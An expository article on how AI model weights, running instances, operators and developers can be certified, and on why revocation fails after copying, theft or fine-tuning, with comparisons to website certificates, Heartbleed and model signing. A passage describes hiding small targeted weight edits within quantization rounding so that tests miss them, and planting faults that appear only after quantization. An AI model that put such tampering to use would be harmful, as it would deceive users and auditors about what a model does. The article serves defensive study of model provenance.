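# Certifying AI model instances and revoking certificates after copying or fine-tuning

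## What a certificate for an AI system can cover

A certificate for an AI system is a signed statement that a model, a running copy of it or the organisation behind it meets some requirement. The issuer, which grants the certificate, might be a regulator, a testing laboratory or an auditing firm. The relying party is whoever uses the certificate to decide what to accept, such as a hospital buying software or a program deciding whether to deal with another program. An issuer that no longer stands by its statement can revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it before its end date.

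AI models are awkward to certify. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which developers store as ordinary files. Anyone who has the files can copy them exactly, run them on rented machines, or change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. So even if a certificate is genuine and was true when issued, it may be impossible to tell which of the systems since derived from those files it covers, or whether revoking it would stop any of them.

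### Keys, hashes and signatures

Digital signatures, which predate modern AI, use two mathematically related numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which applies to US federal agencies, describes the usual steps. The signer runs the document through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint, which changes if even one bit of the document changes. The signing algorithm then uses the fingerprint and the private key to produce the signature. The recipient computes the fingerprint of the received document and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the check passes, nobody has altered the document since it was signed, and the signer held the private key. Both conclusions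 depend on the private key staying secret, and NIST warns that following the standard does not by itself make the surrounding system secure.

When a patient opens a hospital's booking site, the browser can't rely on a public key alone to identify the hospital, because anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim to be the hospital. The hospital therefore applies to a certification authority, which checks who controls the site's address and then signs a certificate, a small file that ties the hospital's public key to its name. Microsoft's *X.509 Public Key Certificates* defines a certificate as a signed data structure that binds a public key to a person, computer or organisation. According to InformIT's *Public-Key Certificates and Certification*, a relying party, in this case the browser, needs assurance that the key is intact and that someone has tied it to its claimed owner in a trustworthy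 way. The authority's signature provides both assurances if the authority did its checking.

A website sends its certificate to every visitor, so an impostor can save a copy and present it. The browser therefore needs something the impostor cannot copy. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the standard for secure web connections, requires the server to give "explicit proof" that it holds the certificate's private key by using that key to sign a hash of the whole exchange so far. The exchange includes a random number that the browser has just chosen, so an impostor cannot reuse an earlier signature. If the signature fails, the browser must drop the connection.

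### Five things a certificate can name

Suppose a developer trains a model for emergency departments. It reads a newly arrived patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes, then proposes one of five levels of urgency. A certification body tests the model and issues a certificate, and a hospital starts using it. It is far from obvious what the body has certified. The certificate could cover at least five different things, and each needs different wording.

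**The weights file.** A certificate could state that the file with a given hash is the one the certifier tested. Anyone with the file can check whether it matches, but the claim is very narrow, because a match doesn't show that the model is any good. The hash is useful mainly because other claims can be attached to it. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril, describe a document covering a model's training data, procedures, cost and legal compliance. It is tied cryptographically to the weights, so any change in them would show. The documents that usually accompany models are not tied to the weights in this way. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out that model cards, the standard fact sheets, depend on honest distributors, and that someone passing on a saved model can falsify them.

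**The model and its behaviour.** A certificate might say that "on 10,000 past cases, the model rated fewer than 1 in 100 life-threatening arrivals as non-urgent." This is the claim the hospital cares about, but it is much harder to stand behind. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for AI agents, notes that the same weights can give different outputs on the same input, and that changing the configuration also alters behaviour. It is still sensible to certify a measured error rate on a named set of cases, but not, at least for now, a promise that the model will never do something. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that a certificate should contain only claims that current science can establish, and expresses doubt that anyone can give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety constraint.

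A certificate can limit how far a model's weights change, which is easy to measure, but this only loosely limits changes in behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to prove that a fine-tuned model differs from its original only within a declared limit, without revealing the weights. In a prototype on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a proof of 1.7 megabytes covered 73 blocks of parameters and took 10.5 milliseconds to check. Sending the weights would have taken 216 megabytes. If the output can move at most L times as far as the weights do, then a change in the weights of size ε or less moves the output by at most Lε. According to the paper, this bound can be conservative. With L at 1,000, a change of 0.01 in the weights allows an output shift of up to 10, even if the real shift is much smaller, so a certifier relying on this bound could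 not promise much about how the model performs triage.

Aguirre and Millet observe that an auditor may correctly certify one model while a dishonest provider puts another into production, and users have no way to tell. The certificate then does not protect a patient whose notes go to the other model.

**The running instance.** Certifying a model instance, meaning one running copy on particular hardware under a particular operator, is appealing because the certificate can include claims about that copy's setup, such as "The copy on the hospital's own server has these instructions, cannot write prescriptions, and takes no action until a nurse confirms its rating." Chan and colleagues define an instance more narrowly, as belonging to a particular user and having its own interaction history, tools and memory, because two instances of one model can behave differently and may deserve different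 treatment. They suggest that a certificate could include claims about the tools an agent can reach, the autonomy its user has authorised and how it handles sensitive information.

Otsuka and colleagues describe existing systems that inspect a running process before giving it a short-lived certificate. These certificates let a relying party distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of the same configured agent. Otsuka and colleagues object that all current mechanisms authenticate only the process, so the relying party learns nothing about the weights inside it or what it will do next.

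A certificate can cover **the operator**, stating for example that a hospital runs the system, has trained its staff to use it, and answers for the results. An AI system has no legal personality, so a person or organization has to be reachable when it does harm. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for establishing who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate can be traced to a driver. The identity need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only in certain cases, such as a lawsuit. Certifying the operator does not establish which model the operator is running.

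A certificate can cover the developer's procedures, such as a claim that the developer tests every release on recent cases before shipping it. An auditor can check this by visiting the company, without interpreting the model's weights. Chan and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider whose policy is to run only agents that have passed certain safety standards. They add that certifying companies may achieve little if large numbers of users modify and deploy agents on their own. The auditor may also fail to check the procedures. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, sold privacy certification to websites, often without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study by Edelman, which Chan and colleagues cite, found evidence that sites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

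A claim about how a particular model was trained is harder to audit than a company's policy. Retraining from the same code and data can produce different weights, so a certifier cannot verify the claim just by retraining the model and comparing the results. Aguirre and Millet instead used a security chip found in most servers to record the training inputs and bind them to the resulting weights. Their prototype worked only for fine-tuning, did not detect poisoned data, and had not undergone an outside audit.

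### The secret that weights lack

An impostor who copies every page and picture of the hospital's booking site, along with its certificate, will still fail the browser's check, because the private key isn't in the pages. The triage model has no such secret. Its file contains all the numbers needed to run it, so the original can't answer any challenge that a copy can't. Anyone who copies the weights can also present the certificate. The issuer's signature is valid, the hash matches, and the test results are true of the copy, so a relying party who checks all three will find nothing wrong. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about agents. They find that a saved model can be copied indefinitely with no cryptographic distinction between the copies, and that uniqueness can't be enforced without a tie to hardware.

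Giving the model its own key is the obvious fix, but it does not prove which model is running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats cryptographic identity as the main trust anchor for an AI agent, correctly noting that an attacker without the private key cannot forge the agent's signature. However, the key is a separate file, and the weights run without it. If the developer stores the two together, anyone who copies the folder gets both, and the copy's signatures are as valid as the original's. Even if nobody steals the key, a signature proves only that the key's holder sent the message, and the holder could have used any model. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the secrets that agents hold today as exportable, broadly scoped, and protected by controls that the agent itself "can be talked out of". It proposes holding the key in hardware, which ties the certificate to a machine.

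In at least one experiment, the weights do depend on a secret. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) computes the weights of an agent's recurrent network from its private key and has a public blockchain recheck the link at every step. Someone who took the weights without the key could not pass that check. However, the weights come from a key-derivation function rather than training, and it is hard to see how this method could produce a model that has learned from patient records.

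*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an ID to be useful. The relying party must have received the ID that its author created, the claimed author must be the real one, the ID must belong to the instance in question, and the relying party must trust the author. Encrypted connections and signatures guard against altered and forged IDs. Copied weights break the match between ID and instance, because an attacker can use the author's ID for their own instances. The paper calls this instance spoofing and proposes binding the ID to each output, much as some companies attach signed origin records to images. This could work while a company runs the system for its users and signs the outputs itself. The paper leaves systems that users run themselves, which would include a stolen triage model, to future work.

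### Three tests

Three things could happen to the triage model after the certification body signs the certificate. Somebody could copy the file, bit for bit, to another machine in the hospital. The hospital could fine-tune the model on its own patients' records. A clinic without permission to use the model could obtain the weights, run them for its own patients, and show the original certificate to anyone who asks. For each event, the table gives the logical position, assuming somebody can check.

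| Subject of the claim | Exact copy | Fine-tuned version | Copy run without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Holds | Fails, because the hash is new | Holds |
| Model and its behaviour | Holds under the tested settings | Unknown until someone retests | Holds under the tested settings, which may not be the clinic's |
| Running instance | Fails, since this is another instance | Fails, since the instance has changed | Fails |
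| Operator | Holds while the same hospital runs it | Holds | Fails |
| Developer's procedures | Holds | Holds for the original training only | Holds |

As the last column shows, the claims that a technician can check most easily, or that a patient would most like to see, remain true of the clinic's stolen copy. Only claims about the instance or the operator exclude the copy, and those need evidence from outside the weights. Fine-tuning causes the opposite problem. As *Training Leaves Traces* notes, any modification breaks a cryptographic hash, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a trivial adjustment from the removal of every safeguard. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues recommends giving a fine-tuned system a new system identifier with a link back to the old one. This records the system's lineage, but the hospital still can't tell from it whether the error rate on the certificate applies.

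For each test, revocation also raises the question of who would notice. The issuer can publish a list of revoked certificates or answer queries online, but either method can influence only the people and programs that check, and neither stops the weights from running.

### What *Infrastructure for AI Agents* left open

Chan and colleagues presented certification of agents in 2025 as a research programme, and their paper leaves much of what the triage case needs as open questions. They ask how anyone can verify that a certificate corresponds to the agent instance they are dealing with. They also ask who should make each kind of claim, such as the user, the company running the agent or an outside auditor, and how others could verify it. The TRUSTe episode motivates another question, about what oversight or transparency issuers should face. The paper also leaves open how certification would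 fit with existing audits, whether existing digital credential formats could support it, and what recourse people should have when a certificate contains a mistake or someone compromises it.

They ask when an issuer should revoke a certificate, and observe that claims about an agent's future behaviour can become outdated the longer it operates. Claims about the triage model could become outdated even if its weights stayed the same, if the mix of patients changed enough. Theft makes revocation harder. If the certification body learns about the clinic and revokes the certificate for the weights file, the honest hospital loses its certificate too, because the two files are identical. Revoking only the clinic's right to operate the model would have no effect, because the clinic never had that right.

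## Website certificates after the Heartbleed key leak

In April 2014, a programming error known as Heartbleed put the private keys of a large share of the world's web servers at risk at once. The servers' owners needed to revoke certificates that had not yet expired and hope that everyone relying on them would notice, as an issuer of model certificates would after a theft. Researchers could observe the response from outside, and most owners did not revoke their certificates.

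### How the flaw exposed private keys

Heartbleed was an error in OpenSSL, a free software library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. OpenSSL supported a "heartbeat", which let a browser check that a connection was still alive. The browser sent a short text and a number giving its length, and the server sent the text back. Versions from March 2012 onwards did not check that the number matched the text. An attacker could send a single character, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive that character followed by about 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) explains that the attacker couldn't choose which part of memory came back, but could repeat the request until a reply contained the site's private key. OpenSSL kept no log of heartbeats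 that a site's owner could check afterwards.

The flaw became public on 7 April, the same day OpenSSL released a corrected version. Installing the correction stopped further leaks but didn't protect keys that had already leaked. A hospital with a vulnerable booking site therefore had to generate a new key pair, because a thief could still use the old key even if the hospital got a new certificate for it. The hospital then had to ask its certification authority to issue a certificate for the new key and revoke the old certificate. Revocation is easy to skip because the site works without it. But without revocation, a thief can present the old certificate and sign with the stolen key until that certificate expires.

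The three tests give different results here than for the triage model. A copy of the hospital's pages and certificate is useless without the key, but only revocation or expiry can stop a thief who has the key. The hospital could rewrite every page, which is the nearest thing to fine-tuning, and its certificate would stay valid, because the certificate ties a key to an address and does not cover the contents. Issuers of website certificates therefore never have to decide whether a changed site still deserves its certificate, but they do have to deal with theft, which proved difficult.

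### What site owners did

Zhang and colleagues used 28 roughly weekly scans of the internet, made between October 2013 and April 2014, to see which certificate each server presented. They kept the 628,692 certificates that belonged to the million most visited sites and that a browser would accept.

Zhang and colleagues then had to work out which servers had ever run a faulty version, although most owners had already installed the correction. They checked which optional features each server supported. Servers running OpenSSL versions with the heartbeat feature lacked a certain other feature, and no other popular web server software had the same combination. The method identified 98.1% of 8,651 servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable on 9 April. It would wrongly count a server that had gone straight from an old, unaffected version to the corrected one. Zhang and colleagues thought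 this was rare but couldn't measure how often it happened.

Researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. By 30 April, just over three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced 26.7% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. Owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases, and 4.1% of these replacements reused the old key, which defeats the purpose. A fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked had at least two years left before they expired.

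Nobody knows how many keys attackers took. Zhang and colleagues mention a parallel study that searched stored network traffic and found no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw before its announcement. That is mildly reassuring about the two years beforehand, but it is not evidence about the weeks afterwards, when attackers knew about the flaw.

The issuers don't seem to have caused the delay. When Zhang and colleagues downloaded the issuers' lists of revoked certificates, 95% were less than a day old, so an issuer could have added a revocation within hours of a request. Revocations also dipped every weekend, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act. Seven administrators answered an informal survey, and some said that they hadn't replaced or revoked anything because they had fixed the software quickly. This is an understandable mistake, but the flaw had been in circulation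 for two years by then, so keys could have been stolen before the fix. The survey is too small to show how common the mistake was.

*Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) points out that when a hosting company obtains a site's certificate and holds its key, the site's owner generally has no direct way to revoke the certificate.

### How a browser can learn of a revocation

Even a prompt revocation protects only visitors whose browsers receive notice of it. The oldest way to notify browsers is a revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates the issuer has revoked. Each certificate contains its serial number and the list's address. A browser opening the hospital's site downloads the list from that address, checks its signature and date, and looks for the serial number of the hospital's certificate.

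The lists can be too big for this, because a browser would have to download a whole list before showing the page, just to look up one number. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, collected 2,800 lists every day for six months. Half were under 900 bytes, but these covered few certificates. The median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 megabytes. A mass theft makes the lists longer just when people need them most. Smith, Dickinson and Seamons (2020), in *Let's Revoke*, cite an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that publishing its enlarged list after Heartbleed cost an extra $400,000 a month.

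With an online status check (OCSP), the browser instead sends the issuer a single certificate's serial number and receives a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually under a kilobyte. However, this shows the issuer which sites each visitor opens, and anyone watching the network can see this too because the queries are unencrypted. The replies can also be out of date. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, found that replies from several popular issuers stayed valid for about seven days. An impostor can keep using a "good" reply from before the revocation until it expires.

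If no reply comes, the browser can either refuse to open the page or carry on. If it refuses, a fault at the issuer blocks access to every site that the issuer has certified. If it carries on, the check is close to worthless, because an attacker who can redirect the hospital's patients to a false site can usually block their queries too. Adam Langley, a Google engineer whom Smith and colleagues quote, compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Almost all browser makers still chose to carry on.

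To avoid the delay and the loss of privacy, the website can fetch the signed reply itself and attach it to the connection, but an impostor's server can leave the reply out. An issuer can mark a certificate so that browsers should reject it without an attached reply. Smith and colleagues report that only 0.032% of live certificates had this mark, and that Chrome did not support it. The reasons they give include faulty server software and the fear that an attack on one issuer's status service could block access to much of the web.

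Browser makers can also collect revocations and send them to every copy of the browser in advance, so the browser doesn't have to look them up when it connects to a site. Google does this for Chrome but capped the list at 250 kilobytes. Liu and colleagues counted about 11.5 million revoked certificates, of which only 0.35% ever appeared on Google's list. The list included 41 of the 392 revoked certificates for the thousand most visited sites. Mozilla's first list for Firefox covered only the certificates of issuers. Mozilla has since developed a compressed format that, according to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), reduces 6.7 gigabytes of serial numbers to a 1.3-megabyte file, so size may no longer be the main obstacle.

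### What browsers did in practice

To find out what browsers checked, Liu and colleagues set up their own certificate issuer, made each browser trust it, and built 244 test cases. In some they revoked the site's certificate, in others they revoked the certificate of an issuer above it, and in others they made the revocation information unreachable. They tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table gives the results for an ordinary site's own certificate.

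| Browser tested in 2015 | Checked with the issuer? | If no answer came |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44, desktop | No | Accepted |
| Firefox 40, desktop | By online status only | Accepted |
| Safari 6 to 8, desktop | By list or online status | Usually accepted |
| Opera 31, desktop | By list or online status | Usually accepted |
| Internet Explorer 11, desktop | By list or online status | Refused |
| Standard browsers on iPhone, Android and Windows phones | No | Accepted |

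Chrome checked more thoroughly for revocation when a site used an "extended validation" certificate, which issuers grant after a stricter identity check. No browser passed every test in its default settings, and no phone browser passed any. Liu and colleagues suspected that the makers of phone browsers had left out revocation checks to save their users' bandwidth.

The same study found that issuers had revoked over 8% of all unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed, but under 1% of those that servers were still presenting. Most of the revoked certificates were therefore ones that their honest owners had already stopped using. Only a thief would have had a reason to present one, and it would have looked valid to a patient on a phone.

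A small trial in April 2026 suggests that the situation has not improved much. An author for APNIC, the registry for internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, obtained a certificate for a test site, revoked it the same day and confirmed that it was on the issuer's revocation list. Two days later, current versions of Firefox, Chrome and Safari all opened the site without a warning. This was one certificate for an obscure site, and the pushed lists give priority to important sites, so a large bank might do better. But the author couldn't work out how an owner could get onto those lists, and the hospital would have the same problem.

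### Expiry instead of revocation

The industry has largely responded by making certificates expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on rules, also made online status services optional and revocation lists compulsory from March 2024. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates and is now the largest issuer, announced in December 2024 that it would stop answering status queries, and it closed the service in 2025. Ristić reports that the service was handling about 12 billion queries a day with almost no benefit, because browsers either didn't ask or ignored a missing reply.

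*Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025* (Aas, 2025) set out Let's Encrypt's plan for certificates that last six days. These became generally available in January 2026, with a lifetime of 160 hours, according to *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026). Site owners have to request them, and *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes the organisation as saying it has no plan to make them the default. Let's Encrypt will also cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and 45 in February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*. The industry-wide limit is due to reach 47 days in 2029. Some identity systems for AI agents also rely on short-lived credentials.

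With revocation, a stolen certificate keeps working until someone notices the theft, reports it, and gets word to every browser. A short-lived certificate expires unless the issuer renews it, and a browser needs only a clock to check. Expiry can even take effect sooner than revocation. APNIC shows a Let's Encrypt revocation list dated nine days before its next update. A browser that keeps its copy for all nine days could receive a revocation notice after a six-day certificate would have expired.

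However, if the hospital's server renews its certificate but keeps its old key, a thief can pair the stolen key with the new certificate, which the site sends to every visitor. Langley's original proposal, which APNIC quotes, was to renew only the certificate and keep the key. That works if the owner knows about the theft and stops renewing. To protect against a silent leak like Heartbleed, the server must also change its key at each renewal, which Smith and colleagues say automated tools now make possible.

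### How long a stolen key stays useful

Suppose the hospital has a 90-day certificate. A thief copies the key on day 10, and the hospital discovers this and revokes the certificate on day 12. Suppose also that 80% of patients' browsers check and learn of the revocation at once, while the other 20% accept the certificate until it expires, 80 days after the theft. The average exposure, meaning the time during which an impostor could fool a patient's browser, is

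0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 80 = 17.6 days.

Browsers that don't check for revocation account for 16 of the 17.6 days, so the average would still have been about 16 days if the hospital had revoked the certificate within minutes. With a 47-day certificate and the same assumptions, the average would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 37 = 9 days.

Now suppose the hospital uses six-day certificates, never revokes them, and renews every four days with a new key. When the thief steals the key, the current certificate is at most four days old. It lasts 160 hours, or 6.7 days, so it has between 2.7 and 6.7 days left, and 4.7 on average. Every patient is exposed for that long, whether or not their browser checks for revocation. The 90-day certificate would match that average only if about 97% of browsers checked. If the hospital never discovers the theft, the average exposure with six-day certificates is still 4.7 days, while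 the 90-day certificate would expose every patient for the full 80 days.

The 80% in this example is an optimistic figure for revocation. It assumes that the thief doesn't block the checks, and in APNIC's trial no browser responded to the revocation.

APNIC still doubts that shorter lifetimes achieve much, because attackers now do their damage within minutes or hours, and cutting lifetimes from 90 days to 45 would not stop them. It also notes that a thief may be able to use a stolen key to obtain further certificates with new keys, which would outlast the original. Both objections seem valid but limited. Expiry does little against a thief who empties accounts on the first afternoon, but it is more useful against someone who wants to read a hospital's traffic for months. Both kinds of attack may be uncommon, since Ristić remarks that "we don't really hear about attacks using stolen keys and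 certificates", which perhaps explains why customers never demanded better revocation.

### When the issuer fails

Short certificate lifetimes make a website more dependent on its issuer. Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, calculates that a server renewing every four days instead of every 60 requests fifteen times as many certificates. If it checks once a day whether a renewal is due, it has about three chances to renew before the old certificate expires, down from about thirty. Ristić advises having staff work at weekends. A valid certificate may also look expired to visitors whose computers have the wrong date, though he has heard few recent complaints about this.

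An outage at the issuer used to be barely noticeable, but short-lived certificates leave less time to fix it. If an outage begins when the hospital's six-day certificate is due for renewal on day four, the hospital has 64 hours before patients start to see warnings. With a 90-day certificate due for renewal on day 60, it would have a month. Status checks also relied on a working issuer, but browsers could ignore a missing reply, whereas ignoring an expiry date would mean giving up the protection.

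An issuer can also lose the trust of browser makers, which makes its certificates useless even if they have months left before they expire. A browser trusts an issuer only because a chain of signatures links it to a name on a list that comes with the browser or operating system. If an issuer's own certificate stops being acceptable, so does every certificate that depends on it. Zhang and colleagues saw this on a small scale, when the revocation of seven issuer certificates invalidated 60 site certificates.

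The breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, showed the effect on a national scale in 2011. That summer an intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one of them, for Google's addresses, to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found but could not be sure it had found them all. Browser makers therefore had no reliable way to block only the false ones, and they removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. Mozilla at first exempted certificates issued under a Dutch government scheme, then withdrew the exemption within days. Government agencies and companies had to get new certificates elsewhere, even though nobody had stolen their keys and their existing certificates were accurate. DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September.

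A body that certified triage models could fail in the same way. If an intruder used its signing key and the body couldn't tell which certificates were false, hospitals would have good reason to reject all of them, including those for models it had tested properly. Recovery would be slower than it was for DigiNotar's customers, because another certification body would have to test each triage model again, while another website authority only has to confirm who controls the address.

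## Signed model weights

A website certificate ties a key to an address, so a hospital can't use one to check whether a model file is the one its developer released. Most people download models from hubs, sites where anyone can upload them. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing on hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle shows whether an uploaded model matches the one its creators trained. Their tool, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in April 2025, lets a developer sign all of a model's files together. The foundation named the format OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that June.

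### How a developer signs a model

The triage model consists of a weights file and several smaller files, including its settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The tool hashes every file and writes a manifest, which lists each file's name and hash. The developer then signs the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

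Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that if each file were signed separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every signature would still pass. One signature over the whole list of files prevents this, though signing each file separately would be simpler. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, points out that a list also lets users check only the files they need.

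The developer can sign with a long-lived private key, but the project recommends Sigstore, a public signing service. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log, which a company can monitor for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

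To check the triage model, the hospital gives the tool the files, the signature and the expected signer's name. The tool checks the signature and the log entry, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest. In a Red Hat demonstration on a small IBM language model, the check succeeded on the original files and failed after one settings file was deleted. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking just before the model loads, because someone could alter the files after the download.

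Sigstore's certificates expire even sooner than the six-day website certificates, but a model's signature stays valid because the log shows that the developer made it before the certificate expired. After that, nobody can use the certificate's key to sign another model. A hospital can therefore still check the signature on a three-year-old model. However, the signature also stays valid if the model turns out to be dangerous, and the announcements of the tool and format describe no way to withdraw it.

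### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since they were signed and that the signer controlled a particular key or account. It protects well against a hub, or an intruder at a hub, swapping the triage model for another. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but suggests that developers also sign claims about these. A developer could sign the statement that the triage model under-rated fewer than 1 in 100 life-threatening cases, and everyone would know who was responsible if that were false. The paper recommends trusting a signer less in future after a false claim. That is reasonable, but a hospital that stops trusting a signer altogether also rejects the signer's good models, much as browsers rejected DigiNotar's accurate certificates.

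The coalition goes too far when it says that signing and the records built on it make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a developer can train a model negligently and still sign it correctly.

A signature on a file also can't show which model a remote service is using, because the user never receives the file. Flores (2026), in *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes that providers sign each response together with a model identifier. Any false identifier would then be on record under the provider's signature, which may be some deterrent, but a provider could still substitute a cheaper model and sign the name of the better one.

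An OMS signature gives the same results on the three tests as any other claim about a weights file. It verifies on an exact copy, including one that a clinic runs without permission, and fails on a fine-tuned version. The clinic can also delete the signature without affecting how the model runs.

The Coalition for Secure AI nevertheless lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing. It reasons that if a company signs everything it makes, nobody can pass off another model as the company's work. This protects the company's name, but it doesn't stop a clinic from using stolen weights without saying where they came from.

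### Converted files

Fine-tuning is a real change to the model, so a failed check is a useful warning. But the check also fails after routine conversions, because they produce files with new hashes. Examples include converting the triage model to a format that other software can read, or quantizing it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, observe that people who run models on their own machines typically use quantized files, usually made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature doesn't cover these files.

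Anyone can sign a converted model file under their own name, including the person who converted it. The signature proves where the file came from but not that the conversion was faithful, because a dishonest converter could insert a fault and still sign the result validly. To check the conversion, somebody has to repeat it from the signed original and compare the hashes. Software projects already check programs this way, and rebuilding reproduces over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

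Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for quantized models, on Hugging Face in August 2026, and excluded two that held no weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it from the record alone. The publishers are not entirely to blame, because the format has no field for some of the details. In 148 cases, the source weights and other necessary data were available, at least in principle.

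They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good records. The published descriptions alone were enough to reproduce one file. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched exactly on a standard PC processor. One detail was a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds numbers, and the other was a list of the parts of the model that the publisher had stored at higher precision.

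The rounding matters because two honest people can convert the same model and get different files. Three of the four quantized formats that Liu and Tsai tested gave different results on two kinds of processor. Changing a compiler setting made all four match with no measurable loss of quality, but the main conversion software still didn't use that setting by default in September 2026. Without it, a mismatch could come from either tampering or rounding. Liu and Tsai estimated that an attacker could spread about 2 million small edits through a model with 1.5 billion weights before a statistical test could distinguish them from rounding. A targeted attack needs far fewer edits. Liu and Tsai got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making small changes to the numbers for a single word, and their statistical tests did not detect the changes.

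Repeating the conversion exactly would catch any such edit, but not a fault that the developer had planted in the original to appear only after quantization, because an honest conversion would reproduce it. Repetition is also much less practical for fine-tuning, since repeating a training run can give different weights. A hospital that receives a fine-tuned model therefore has to rely largely on the trainer's account of its origin.

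### Records of a model's parents

A signed lineage record puts that statement in a standard form, with the hash of a derivative model and the hashes of whatever went into it. If the hospital fine-tunes the triage model and signs such a record, a relying party can look up the original model and check its signature too.

C2PA, a coalition best known for signed records of where images came from, has extended its format to models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a fine-tuned model as having two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each ingredient's entry can include a hash and a link to the file. The same applies to an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained and distributed separately from the base model it requires. C2PA also recommends that developers record each intermediate version they save during training, along with the version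 before it, so that users can trace two releases back to the point where they diverged.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a longer chain of signed records. The proposal is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body that has not endorsed it. The first version, from March 2026, has records for the training data, the weights, any quantized version, the deployment and each output. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so an auditor can trace a single triage rating back to the training data. The quantization record identifies the source weights and lists how much each layer differs from them. Liu and Tsai object that a small targeted edit could stay within the tolerances for such differences.

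The March version mentions fine-tuning as a stage in a model's lifecycle but has no separate record for it. The hospital could create a weights record for its new model and link it to a record of the patient data, but the format has no field for the parent model. C2PA's format suits the triage case better.

Both schemes depend on builders naming the parent model. A builder who stole the original, or who doesn't want the trouble of naming it, can sign a record that omits the parent, and every signature will still be valid. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) report that claims about a model's data and origins are rarely bound cryptographically to the model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution* (2026) is one of several attempts to detect ancestry from the models themselves, without signatures.

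### Whether revocation should reach descendants

Suppose the certification body withdraws the triage model's certificate after the hospital has fine-tuned the model. Whether the hospital's version should also lose its certificate depends on why the body withdrew the original one.

If the body finds a hidden fault in the original, the hospital probably needs to stop using its version until someone retests it, because fine-tuning may not have removed the fault. If the body finds that it ran its own test badly, any claim the hospital carried over from that test is no longer supported, but an error rate the hospital measured itself is still valid. If an intruder used the developer's signing key, the hospital only needs to check that the model it fine-tuned was a genuine release. If the developer has only stopped paying for certification, neither model has changed.

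Automatically revoking the certificates of all a model's descendants would decertify many sound models, but never doing so would leave some dangerous ones certified. A sensible rule might be to suspend descendants' certificates when the original's was revoked because of its weights or training data, and to let each owner show that the problem doesn't apply to their model. The revocation notice would have to state the reason in machine-readable form.

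The relying party would also need to follow the chain back to the original model, because checking only the immediate parent could miss a problem further back. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of derivation away from the original.

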